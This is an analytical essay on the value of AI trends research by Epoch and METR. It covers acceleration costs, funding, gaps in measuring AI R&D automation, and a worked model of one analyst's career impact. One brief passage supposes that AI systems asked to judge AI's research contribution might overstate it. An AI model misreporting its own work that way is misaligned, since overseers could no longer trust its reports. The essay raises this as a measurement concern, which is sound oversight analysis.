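We can estimate how many days sooner a project makes AI advances arrive by taking the speed-up it would cause if nobody else had done anything similar, then multiplying by the share that wouldn't have happened without the research organisation. A project that makes the whole field move 1% faster for two years saves 7.3 days before that multiplication. The figures below are invented, apart from the seven days calculated earlier.

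| Source of acceleration | Days if nobody else had supplied it | Share due to Epoch | Days due to Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better scaling law | 7 | 5% | 0.4 |
| A benchmark that speeds up the field by 0.5% for two years | 3.7 | 20% | 0.7 |
| A start-up that speeds up the field by 1% for two years | 7.3 | 25% | 1.8 |

The total is about three days. Most of that comes from the start-up, which would add very little if its founders would have started it without working at Epoch.

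The harm from losing three days depends on what people would do with more time. If another year of preparation would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points, losing three days raises it by about 0.04 points. If the research has a 1% chance of changing a decision that lowers the risk by one percentage point, it reduces the risk by 0.01 points on average. A more optimistic estimate of that reduction might be 0.1 points.

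| Risk removed by a year's delay | Risk added by three days | Net change if better decisions remove 0.01 points | Net change if they remove 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.041 | +0.031 | −0.059 |
| 1 point | 0.008 | −0.002 | −0.092 |
| 0.1 points | 0.001 | −0.009 | −0.099 |

With the lower estimate, the research increases risk if a year's delay would reduce risk by more than about 1.2 points. With the higher estimate, the threshold is 12 points, and few people believe a year's delay would reduce risk that much. Two donors who agree on everything Epoch has done could therefore still disagree about whether to fund it.

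Some people would also count AI's benefits. Sevilla has said that he wouldn't accept a 100-year delay even if it cut the chance that AI is bad for the world from 15% to 1%. That reduction averages 0.14 percentage points per year of delay, close to the bottom row. He stressed that nobody is likely to face such a choice. His main reason was that everyone he knows would probably be dead by then, which doesn't apply to a three-day delay. Still, someone who shares his view may see acceleration as another benefit of the research. A donor who cares only about reducing risk would leave AI's benefits out.

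The timing of a speedup also matters. Safety researchers might learn more in a week with a very advanced model than in a month with today's models, so a project that shortens the final stretch before AI can do its own research could be worse than one that speeds up development by the same amount of time now. This makes Mechanize more worrying than FrontierMath to anyone who expects automated programming to speed up AI research. Barnett doesn't expect a runaway cycle, so he would consider losing time in that final stretch much less harmful.

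The estimate is more useful for choosing between projects than for judging Epoch as a whole. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $2.7 million specifically for its public tracker of data centres. Regulators can learn a good deal from the tracker, and it probably does little to help developers build better models. A benchmark that one developer owns and can run at will is much harder to justify on safety grounds, unless its scores change a decision that evidence that was easier to get wouldn't have changed.

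## Who else would produce this evidence, and what is still missing?

A donor who pays for a data-centre tracker reduces risk only if nobody else would have published the same information. If Epoch closed, people could keep using copies of its data, but its records of new models and building sites would be out of date within months. The public's loss would depend on which parts of its work other organisations could take over.

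Other candidates to produce this evidence include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities; Stanford University's AI Index, an annual compilation of statistics about AI; and Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models' scores, speeds and prices.

| Producer | Main public output | What it gets from others |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch | Training compute, data centres, chip sales, the ECI | Many benchmark scores from developers and other testers |
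| METR | Time horizons, assessments inside companies | Testing software from AISI, model access from developers |
| AISI | Safety tests, testing software | Model access from developers |
| AI Index | Yearly overview | Epoch's data, public rankings |
| Artificial Analysis | Scores, speeds and prices | Model access, mostly through products on sale |
| Developers | Safety reports, figures on their own use of AI | Methods from Epoch |

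### Shared data and shared methods

These organisations are less independent of each other than the list suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Work with our experts*, the AI Index relies on Epoch for information on models, bottlenecks and the costs of training and running AI. Someone who cites both for the cost of training a model may be citing one estimate twice. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also acknowledges that organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the field's data.

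METR has ties to both AISI and Epoch. In January 2026 it moved its evaluations from its own software to Inspect, which AISI built (METR, 2026). It also funded Epoch's work on a benchmark of long programming tasks, and METR's Ajeya Cotra was on Epoch's board at the start of 2026.

The ECI may be the most important shared method. Anthropic tracks its progress with its own version of the index, and METR used that version to measure the company's acceleration. If the index overstates or understates progress at the top of its scale, Epoch, Anthropic and METR could all make the same mistake, and their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

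The ECI would be fairly easy to replace, because its method is public and several other rankings exist. One is the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In March, Stanford HAI found a gap of 22 points between the companies in first and fourth place. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the leader's model to the fourth company's only about 53% of the time. A regulator wouldn't learn much more about those four companies from another ranking.

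Epoch's compute estimates and data-centre counts would be harder to replace. The AI Index couldn't fill in for Epoch, because it relies on Epoch for data. A commercial firm might take over the satellite work, since clients already pay for monitoring of data centres, but it would probably sell the results to subscribers such as investors, and the public would lose access to them.

If METR closed, other testers could maintain something like its time-horizon chart. But its work inside Anthropic depended on access that few outsiders have had. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could eventually do similar work, if the companies let them publish.

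### Epoch's money

Epoch began 2026 looking for funds. In January Epoch AI was trying to raise $3 million and thought it could use another $10 million productively. It had three short investigations ready to start, on the cost of running models, the supply of training data, and who uses AI. By the end of October it had listed nearly $27 million in new grants, twice what it had said it could use. Almost all of it came from Coefficient Giving, whose grants since 2022 Epoch AI lists in full:

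| Year | Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $2.0 million |
| 2023 | $7.1 million |
| 2024 | $4.1 million |
| 2025 | $8.6 million |
| 2026 | $26.1 million |

The total is $47.8 million, nearly half of which is the $22.7 million grant in October 2026. At Epoch's 2025 rate of spending, this grant would last four and a half years. If spending keeps growing by 70% a year, as it did in 2025, and Epoch starts using the grant in January 2027, it will last about 16 months.

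For another donor, the grant changes what a donation would buy. An organisation usually funds its best projects first, so each further dollar goes to something less useful. In a simple model, the value of the research is $Q \ln B$, where $B$ is the budget and $Q$ is the importance of the open questions. The next dollar is then worth

$$\frac{Q}{B}$$

If Epoch's budget doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much, unless the open questions have also become twice as important. They may have, since the possibility that AI is speeding up its own development matters more now than when Epoch spent $5 million a year. But a donor in November 2026 should ask which project would go unfunded without the donation, because the list from January no longer shows that.

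Coefficient Giving accounts for about 96% of the donations for which Epoch lists an amount. The list omits gifts below $70,000. Income from paying clients seems small by comparison. Epoch raised $10.3 million from donors and clients together in 2025, and the listed donations for that year total about $10 million, though some of the grant money may have arrived later.

Epoch says it puts a high priority on editorial control, and it publishes its funders' names, so a donor would struggle to suppress a result quietly. A subtler danger is that staff choose questions that their main funder, Coefficient Giving, cares about and neglect others. Coefficient Giving uses Epoch's estimates to set its AI strategy, so it has reason to want them to be accurate. But this also means that one foundation's view of what matters affects both the evidence and a large share of the funding guided by it.

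Coefficient Giving could also stop funding this work, as it has already closed its forecasting fund. The next most regular donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave $646,000 in 2026, enough for less than seven weeks of Epoch's spending at its 2025 rate.

### How much AI research AI is doing

The most important missing evidence is an independent measure, tracked over time, of how far AI automates AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data consists mainly of benchmarks, which may not reflect automation in real work. Benchmarks also can't show whether automation speeds up dangerous capabilities more than it speeds up safety research. Anthropic also says in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't reveal AI's effect on AI development, and that measuring this effect requires evidence from inside AI companies.

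Anthropic publishes the R&D Automation Index, a series that estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. The company noted that its own models made the ratings.

A biased rater doesn't necessarily produce a false trend. Suppose the rater correctly recognises a fraction $s$ of the work that Claude really leads, and wrongly counts a fraction $f$ of the rest. Then

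$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{measured share} - f}{s - f}$$

The February reading was under 1%, so $f$ must have been below 1% then. If it stayed there, the true share in August was at least 25%, and false positives can't explain the rise. But $f$ may have gone up if a newer model rated more generously, or if researchers started giving Claude work that looks more independent than it is. People could check this by rating a random sample themselves, though only Anthropic can supply one. Rating 400 pieces of work would give the August share to within about 4 percentage points.

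Asking employees isn't a good substitute. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. By October, staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. The company's measured progress had only about doubled. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and a speed-up in one person's work isn't the same as a speed-up in the company's progress.

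OpenAI publishes more detail, estimating that in October its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. An average over all research tasks hides these differences, and it would rise if researchers simply delegated more monitoring.

OpenAI's figures and Anthropic's can't be compared, because one counts successful tasks and the other counts work that AI leads. Publication is also voluntary, so a company could stop publishing just when the numbers became alarming. OpenAI (2026) promised in September to remain transparent while protecting proprietary information, and it thinks the law should require all labs to report such indicators.

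### Whether METR's study closed the gap

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) partly closed this gap, for one company at one time. Anthropic had put AI's effect on its research below a factor of two in its public August report. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

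Outsiders couldn't have found this by testing the released models. Including the unreleased models rules out the argument that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. As thezvi points out, one could make that argument from the released models alone. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's latest model documentation, to 1.9, according to Infobae.

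But outsiders cannot repeat METR's analysis. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, though this would not be independent.

METR has some independence because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. A bigger weakness is that Anthropic can decline to invite it back. Tracking a trend requires repeating the same measurement every few months, which can't be done in one visit.

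### Training compute and tests that run out

There don't seem to be any public estimates of training compute for the leading closed models released in 2026. Developers keep the models' size, training data and training time secret, so Epoch's usual methods have little to work with. Satellite images can provide a limit:

$$\text{compute} = \text{power} \times \text{operations per joule} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}$$

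Suppose a site's chips draw 500 megawatts, can do 10^12 operations per joule, and run at 40% of their maximum speed. In 100 days they could do about 1.7×10^27 operations. If the developer used only a fifth of the site for 20 days, the total would be about 7×10^25. The first total is far above California's threshold of 10^26 operations and the second is below it, but satellite images of the building would look the same in both cases.

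Capability tests have a different problem because models become too capable for them to measure. This happened to METR's enlarged task set within months. The November update added tasks that were beyond the best models for a while. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models could do was doubling every 3.6 months, and at that pace they would reach tasks of a working month about seven months later.

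Human labour makes longer tests expensive. If three people each attempted 50 tasks that take a working month apiece, they would work about 25,000 hours. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid its earlier contractors, this would cost $1.25 million to $2.5 million. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year, and the cost of timing people on tasks at that limit would grow tenfold too. No donor can fund that growth for long. Testers can estimate the human times instead, but they then lose precision on the longest tasks, where they most need it.

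High reliability is even harder to measure. A model that succeeds 99% of the time would fail only about three of 300 tasks, so a tester needs hundreds of varied tasks of each length, with almost no marking errors. METR already warns that its limited capacity may cause it to measure some models late or skip them. METR and Epoch have built MirrorCode, a benchmark of long programming projects, which Bogaart and colleagues announced in June. This adds to the supply of long tasks, but programming tasks are also the easiest to mark. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and said that much more work was needed.

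### Which answers a decision is waiting for

| Missing or additional evidence | Decision it could affect | Can outsiders supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI's contribution to the pace of AI research | Whether Anthropic's extra protections are due | Only with access to company data |
| Tests of long, open-ended research | Whether models have reached developers' research thresholds | Yes for released models, at rising cost |
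| Training compute of closed 2026 models | California's yearly review of its definitions | Roughly |
| Another ranking of released models | Mostly customers' choice of product | Yes, and several already do |

AI's contribution to research comes first because a decision already depends on it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Google DeepMind has similar thresholds. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists them as not reached, and gives a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one before the end of 2027. No outsider has published a similar assessment of Google, so a second study might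 be more useful there than at Anthropic.

Tests of open-ended research come next because they could inform the same thresholds. The pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute suggests they might also settle much of the dispute about whether progress will accelerate.

Compute estimates rank lower than their prominence suggests, because the EU's AI Office can ask a developer for the figure and California probably needs only a rough count of the models its definitions cover. Public estimates would still help outsiders notice a developer that had failed to notify the regulator.

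### What outsiders and AI systems can do

Outsiders can make company data more useful even when they can't see it. In June Epoch AI published a list of more than 60 tasks in AI research, each with a score from 0 to 5 for how far AI had automated it in the judgement of Epoch's staff. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI used a framework from Epoch to sort its agents' activity into six phases of research, and found that the agents rarely did high-level planning. If Anthropic and Google reported their data in the same categories, readers could compare the three companies without seeing any confidential records. Writing good definitions also costs much less than running a new benchmark.

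AI systems will probably take over much of the routine data collection soon. They can already rerun the code behind published papers. Anthropic says models went from reproducing about 20% of results on one benchmark in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later. Finding a model's size in a technical report or reading a building permit looks no harder. The cost is also falling, by a factor of 13 a year according to a September headline from Epoch AI.

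Checking will take longer to automate. If an AI system filled in one figure for each of the 3,500 models in Epoch's database and got 95% right, 175 would be wrong, and someone would have to find them. The AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff rejected suggest that deciding what to measure is even harder to automate. AI systems might also overstate how much research AI systems are doing if they were asked to judge it. Owen and Bye answered "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise" when they asked in an October headline for Epoch whether AI could automate AI research.

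## How would one estimate the impact of one analyst's career?

Even if trends research is worth funding, a particular analyst might do more good in another job. To find out, she can estimate the value of everything her organisation produces, work out how much of that value wouldn't exist without her, and compare it with what she could do elsewhere. Nobody has good data for most of these steps. The figures below are illustrative, except for Epoch's spending and staff numbers. The dollar value given for a piece of work is the amount of ordinary AI safety spending that would do as much good.

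### From the organisation's output to one analyst

Suppose the funders and agencies that use an organisation's trend data direct $500 million a year. If the data informs 20% of that, or $100 million, and makes that part 10% more effective, the organisation's work is worth as much as another $10 million a year in funding.

A 10% improvement is a lot to expect from a dataset. Users would have to move, for example, a tenth of the $100 million to projects that do twice as much good per dollar. If they moved the same tenth to projects only 20% better, the improvement would be 2%. The work would then be worth $2 million, less than half the $5 million Epoch AI spent in 2025. The improvement would have to be at least 5% to cover that spending.

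The $10 million should also leave out anything that users would have learned from someone else. *Doing good together*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives an example of overcounting. A research group and a group that publicises its research each spend $6, and together they raise $10 in donations. Donors would have given nothing if either group were missing, so each can claim the full $10 and look worthwhile, even though together they spent $12. The same thing could happen if Epoch supplied a growth rate, a forecasting group turned it into a date, and both claimed the full value of a grant that changed because of the date.

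Epoch had 21 full-time staff in 2025, so if its research were worth $10 million a year, the average would be about $476,000 per person. One more analyst probably adds less than that because the organisation has already started the projects it thought were best. If she adds half the average, which is a guess, her work is worth $238,000 a year. Half would be right if the value of the research grew with the square root of the number of staff, so that doubling the staff raised the value by 41%.

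The fraction could also be above one. In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, a podcast with the then head of 80,000 Hours, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) point out that each new person in a small organisation may add more than the last, because staff can specialise.

By coincidence, Epoch also spent $238,000 per full-time employee in 2025. If hiring one more analyst cost that much, a donor would only break even on her post, even though the whole organisation was producing twice the value of its budget. The cost is probably lower, since some of Epoch's spending wouldn't rise with every new hire.

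### The dispute over replaceability

If the analyst turned the job down, the organisation would probably hire the next candidate. If that person would do 80% as well, the analyst adds only the remaining 20%, or about $48,000 a year. Career advisers have argued about this step for more than a decade.

80,000 Hours made this correction for replaceability central to its early advice. According to its article *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), replaceability had become a core concept in effective altruists' discussions of careers. Some concluded that a job at a charity achieved very little. They thought it better to earn a high salary and donate much of it, because whoever took the high-paying job instead would probably have kept the money.

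In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn accepted that people should compare what they do with what would have happened otherwise, but called the replaceability consideration itself "highly suspect". Todd replied that 80,000 Hours had never told people that a harmful career does no net harm because someone else would have taken the job. But in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours admitted that it had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view, suggesting that a person's direct impact is typically near zero and using this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. It apologised, partly because it might have put people off working at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

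One reason for the retreat was that the best candidate may be much better than the next. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) tested this by simulating random applicants. When ability followed a bell curve, the gap between the best two shrank as more people applied. If one standard deviation is 20% of the average person's output, the second-best of 100 applicants would typically do about 95% as well as the best, and the analyst would add only about $12,000.

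In some jobs, though, output may be distributed more like income, with a few people producing many times as much as the median. In simulations with a wide distribution of this kind, the gap between the best two applicants grew with the size of the pool, because a larger one was more likely to include someone exceptional. So even when a job attracts hundreds of applicants, the second-best can be much less productive than the best.

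Under this kind of distribution, the second-best of 100 people would do 80% as well as the best if a person one standard deviation above the median produced about 1.9 times the median. Nobody has measured whether trends analysts differ that much. 80,000 Hours was unsure how much people differ in most jobs. It had some evidence that output follows a bell curve even in complex work such as medicine, but suspected that the best academic researchers are much further ahead of their peers.

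Employers tend to report large gaps between their top two candidates. One person who had recruited for effective altruist organisations for more than six years couldn't recall a case where the two were indistinguishable, and guessed that the best might have twice the impact of the next. Survey figures put the gap at about a third of the job's value. Taken literally, a sceptic said, this means that an employer would be as happy to have the first choice for about two-thirds of the week as the second choice full-time, for the same salary. That seems unlikely for most junior jobs.

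Employers also never see the rejected candidate do the job. They choose whoever looks best in interviews and trials, and that person often did well partly by luck, so the real gap between the two candidates is usually smaller than it looked. When 80,000 Hours added assessment errors to its simulation, the gaps shrank.

How much an analyst adds beyond what her replacement would have done depends heavily on how many people are hired at once. In one of the simulations, the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates was a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. Suppose Epoch uses its recent $22.7 million grant to hire ten analysts in one round, and hires the eleventh candidate if any of the ten says no. The weakest of the ten then adds almost nothing beyond what the eleventh would have done, while the strongest may add a great deal. Applicants rarely know where they ranked, but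 they can ask.

Koehler and colleagues report Todd's guess that the job market typically cuts a person's apparent impact by about half, which would leave the analyst with $119,000. He considers this correction small compared with the uncertainty about whether an organisation does any good, and advises people to think more about the organisation and how well they suit the job. He is right about the example if the correction is a half. But if the next candidate would do 95% as well as the analyst, her impact must be divided by twenty, which is too large a correction to ignore.

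### When the post would otherwise stay empty

Sometimes there is no acceptable second candidate. A fast-growing organisation may hire everyone who meets its standard and still have vacancies. Todd's example is Open Philanthropy's recruitment of research analysts in 2018. More than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and the foundation could easily have paid for more analysts, but it tried out 12 people and hired five. Todd says he doesn't know why it stopped at five. If it lacked managers to train more people, it would have replaced anyone who turned down one of the five places.

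If the post would stay empty without her, the analyst's contribution rises from $48,000 to the full $238,000. But her employer would also save the money it spends on her. If that is $150,000, and the employer or its donors would put it to ordinary good use, her net contribution is $88,000. If someone else would take the job at the same salary, the employer spends the same amount either way, so the cost doesn't affect the comparison.

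The analyst will usually be unsure which case she is in. With a 25% chance that the post would stay empty, her expected contribution is

$$0.25 \times \$88{,}000 + 0.75 \times \$48{,}000 = \$58{,}000$$

Ignoring the salary would give an estimate of about $95,000. So an employer who says "we won't hire anyone if you say no" gives her a good reason to accept, but a weaker one than it sounds.

### What happens to the displaced candidate

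The person who didn't get the job will do something else. 80,000 Hours now includes this in its treatment of replaceability, with an example in which Amy takes an opportunity that Bob might otherwise have taken:

$$\text{Amy's impact} = \text{value of the work} - \text{part that would have happened anyway} + \text{value of what Bob does instead}$$

The two corrections partly offset each other. The more likely Bob was to do the work without Amy, the less she adds by doing it, but the more likely she is to have freed him for another job. People who say "someone else will do it" often subtract the work Bob would have done but forget to add the value of what he does instead.

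Suppose the displaced candidate in the example joins a safety nonprofit and adds $40,000 a year more in value than it would have had without him. The analyst can add that to her $48,000. But the $40,000 must account for the person he displaces at the nonprofit, and for whoever that person displaces in turn. The chain ends when someone fills a post that would have stayed empty or comes from a job unrelated to AI risk.

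80,000 Hours says it's fine to leave out the third term if Bob doesn't share Amy's aims and would otherwise do something of little value. For AI work, leaving it out can overstate Amy's impact, because Bob might go to a company that speeds up AI. If Amy thinks that is harmful, the term is negative.

By the same reasoning, an analyst shouldn't always take the job she is best at. She might be slightly better at trends research than at government work. But if her rival for the research job would be nearly as good at it and very bad at government work, the two of them would achieve more together if she worked in government and her rival did the research.

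80,000 Hours has a stake in these questions because it advises job-seekers and helps organisations hire. Its largest funder as of 2023 was Coefficient Giving, which also funds Epoch. These ties might incline it to tell people to apply, although the formula is just arithmetic.

### Harm, later jobs and the best alternative

An analyst's work can also do harm, mostly by speeding up AI. Suppose hers does $30,000 worth of harm a year and the next candidate's would do $24,000 worth. If she takes the job, she is responsible for only the extra $6,000 a year because, as with benefits, we subtract the harm that someone else would have done anyway.

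Some people reject that subtraction on principle. 80,000 Hours notes that under most non-consequentialist moral theories, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do it anyway. An analyst who believes a project is dangerous can refuse to work on it without first proving that nobody else would take it over. She may also worry that the work would damage her character or encourage others to do it.

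The analyst should count the impact of later jobs only to the extent that this job changes her chances of getting them. Suppose two years of trends research raises her chance of a senior government post from 10% to 16%, and she would do $1 million more good there over five years than a replacement would. The expected gain is 6% of $1 million, or $60,000, which is $30,000 for each year as an analyst. If the same two years also raised her chance of founding a company that did $2 million worth of harm by three percentage points, the expected harm would be $60,000 too, canceling the gain. One of Epoch's founders left to start a safety group and another left to automate jobs, so an analyst should expect her later career to affect her total impact, though it could do either good or harm.

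Timelines affect this step more than any other. If there is only a 50% chance that people will still be doing the government job by the time she could get it, the gain falls to $15,000 a year. In the introduction to a 2026 interview with Todd, Qureshi says the hours left in a career matter more than ever because AI is advancing so rapidly. Someone who agrees should be wary of taking a job mainly for what it might lead to in ten years.

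Last comes the best alternative. Suppose the analyst could take another job worth $90,000 a year, after allowing for costs, replacements and its own later prospects. The whole estimate is then

$$48 - 6 + 30 + 40 - 90 = 22$$

in thousands of dollars a year. Trends research is slightly the better choice, but the margin is smaller than the likely error in most of the numbers that produced it.

### Which assumptions matter most

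The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The first column of figures is what the analyst adds beyond what would have happened in that post without them. The second also counts harm, later jobs, the displaced candidate and the alternative.

| Assumption changed | Added in the post | Gain over the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| None | $48,000 | $22,000 |
| Data improves decisions by 2%, not 10% | $10,000 | −$16,000 |
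| Data informs 5% of spending, not 20% | $12,000 | −$14,000 |
| She adds as much as the average employee | $95,000 | $69,000 |
| Next candidate would do 95% as well | $12,000 | −$14,000 |
| Next candidate would do half as well | $119,000 | $93,000 |
| Displaced candidate leaves the field | $48,000 | −$18,000 |
| Post would otherwise stay empty | $88,000 | −$2,000 |

In the last row, she adds more in the post but the overall gain is smaller, because the post would otherwise stay empty. Taking it therefore frees nobody for other work, and she is responsible for all $30,000 of the harm instead of $6,000.

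The two least certain inputs are how much the data improves decisions and how much better the analyst is than the next candidate. Each could be several times higher or lower, and the first could be negative if users respond badly to accurate data. The number of staff and the budget are easy to look up but affect the estimate much less. An analyst with only a weekend to work on the estimate would learn the most by talking to users and the hiring manager.

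She should also use the average of the possible improvements, not the most likely one. If there is a 25% chance that the data improves decisions by 10%, a 50% chance that it improves them by 2% and a 25% chance that it does nothing, the average is 3.5%. That is nearly twice the most likely figure, but still too low for the organisation in the example to cover $5 million of spending.

### Gathering evidence on one person's influence

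Before starting a study, an analyst can ask its likely users which results would change their plans. A good answer is specific. A regulator, for instance, might say he would request five more inspectors if the study forecast more than 100 models above a threshold within two years. Suppose ten users each name a result with a one-in-ten chance of occurring, and half of them would follow through if it did. The study should then change 0.5 decisions on average (10 × 0.1 × 0.5). If nobody can name a result, she can change the study before spending months on it.

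However, people overestimate how open they are to evidence, and they may be polite to someone offering free work. An official may not have the authority to promise anything. The analyst can also ask only about results she has thought of, so this method will miss the value of results she didn't expect.

Once the work is out, the analyst can log what each regular user was planning, what they did and what they say they would have done without the data. She has to include decisions that didn't change, or the log will show only her successes. She should also record how long any change would have taken without her. 80,000 Hours usually assumes that people would have changed their career plans eventually, and typically credits itself with speeding up the change by one to three years. Similarly, if a better rule is worth $1 million a year for ten years, but the regulator would have adopted it a year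 later anyway, the analyst's data contributed $1 million, not $10 million.

The log relies on users' guesses about what they would otherwise have done, and grateful users are the most likely to reply. An analyst whose job depends on the log may also interpret users' answers generously, so someone outside the team could judge the entries without knowing whose work they concern.

Written records are less distorted by flattery than people's accounts. The analyst can pick a decision and trace it back through drafts, minutes and emails, as a historian would. If a draft already contained the final number before her data came out, she didn't cause it, but if the number changed the week after she briefed the drafters, she may have. An unusual rounding or a mistake copied from her work is better evidence than a citation, because officials are unlikely to have got it anywhere else, whereas they might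 add a citation after making up their minds. But tracing one decision can take weeks, and informal remarks leave no record. Companies also rarely release their drafts, so this method will find more influence on governments than on AI developers, even if the analyst affects both equally.

The analyst can learn the most from people who ignored her work, but they are the hardest to reach. She could list every foundation that made a large AI grant in a given year, choose 20 at random and ask each how it decided. Those that never looked at her data may not have heard of it, may have needed it three months earlier or may have had a question it didn't answer. She can address each of these problems, but she can't influence a foundation whose founder had already chosen the grant.

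Some of those foundations will refuse to talk, and others will give a more respectable reason than the real one. A few will have picked up her numbers from a newspaper without knowing they were hers. The sample is also small. Even if none of the 20 had used her data, the share of all foundations using it could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

None of this separates her contribution from her colleagues'. For that, she could ask her manager which projects the team would have dropped if she had left a year ago. To learn about her likely replacement, she could follow 80,000 Hours' suggestion and ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire her. A manager who wants her to stay has a reason to exaggerate her importance in both answers. She would get more reliable evidence from the last time a similar post was vacant, especially how long it took to fill and whether anyone outside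 the team noticed.

### An analyst who distrusts faster AI and one who welcomes it

Suppose two equally good analysts, Maya and Tom, apply for the same post. Maya thinks faster AI progress makes a catastrophe more likely, and Tom thinks it will cure diseases sooner. If we consider only their skill, it makes no difference which of them gets the post.

But they would choose different projects. Maya would improve a tracker that regulators use. Tom would build a benchmark that is just as useful to the public, but developers could also run it every day to improve their models. If Maya thinks the resulting acceleration does $60,000 worth of harm a year, then by her values she does $60,000 worth of good a year by taking the job in Tom's place, even though she is no better at it than he is. Tom might count the same acceleration as a $30,000 benefit, and so think the organisation would lose by choosing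 her.

They might even disagree about which decisions the data has improved. If a government delays a new model by six months because of one of their charts, Maya will log the delay as a success, while Tom may count it as a harm.

What Tom would do without the post also matters. If he would join an AI company, Maya's taking the post would mean he joins a year or two earlier. By her own values, it might be better for him to spend those years counting data centres. But the post might also give him the skills and contacts to found a more successful company later. Maya can't know which would happen, so she should give this less weight than the difference between their projects, which she can learn about by asking him.

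An organisation's rules can narrow the gap between Tom and Maya. If managers choose the projects and check whom they help, the two will produce similar work, and how replaceable each one is will again depend on skill. If analysts choose their own projects, their values matter more. Employing both would also guard against the bias that comes from hiring people with only one view.

### Signs that an analyst should stay or leave

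It helps to choose the tests and a review date in advance, because almost any job seems useful to someone who has done it for five years. Eighteen months is long enough to finish a few studies and see what users did with them.

One well-documented success can be enough to justify staying. In the example, an analyst's work is worth $238,000 a year before allowing for a replacement. She would match that by moving about $2.4 million a year to projects that do 10% more good. Another good sign is that somebody is waiting for her figure, for instance because a company has promised new safeguards if progress reaches a certain rate, or a state has to review its definitions by a fixed date. She also has reason to stay if an important dataset would lapse without her and her employer has tried and failed to find someone else who can maintain it.

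If she asked users before each of two successive studies what result would change their plans, and none could name one, she should change what she measures or leave. She should also consider leaving if her projects increasingly help developers build models and she can't turn those projects down, or if AI systems have taken over the data collection and her employer won't move her to checking their work or designing new measurements.

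A lack of visible results after one year is weaker evidence, since data may change how people think long before it changes a decision. How long she should wait depends on when she expects the most important decisions about AI to be made. If she expects them in the next two years, influence that takes five years to appear is worth little to her.

An analyst should sometimes leave a job that is going well. If her employer could replace her within a month, and a government agency has spent a year failing to fill a job she could do, she would probably reduce more risk at the agency.
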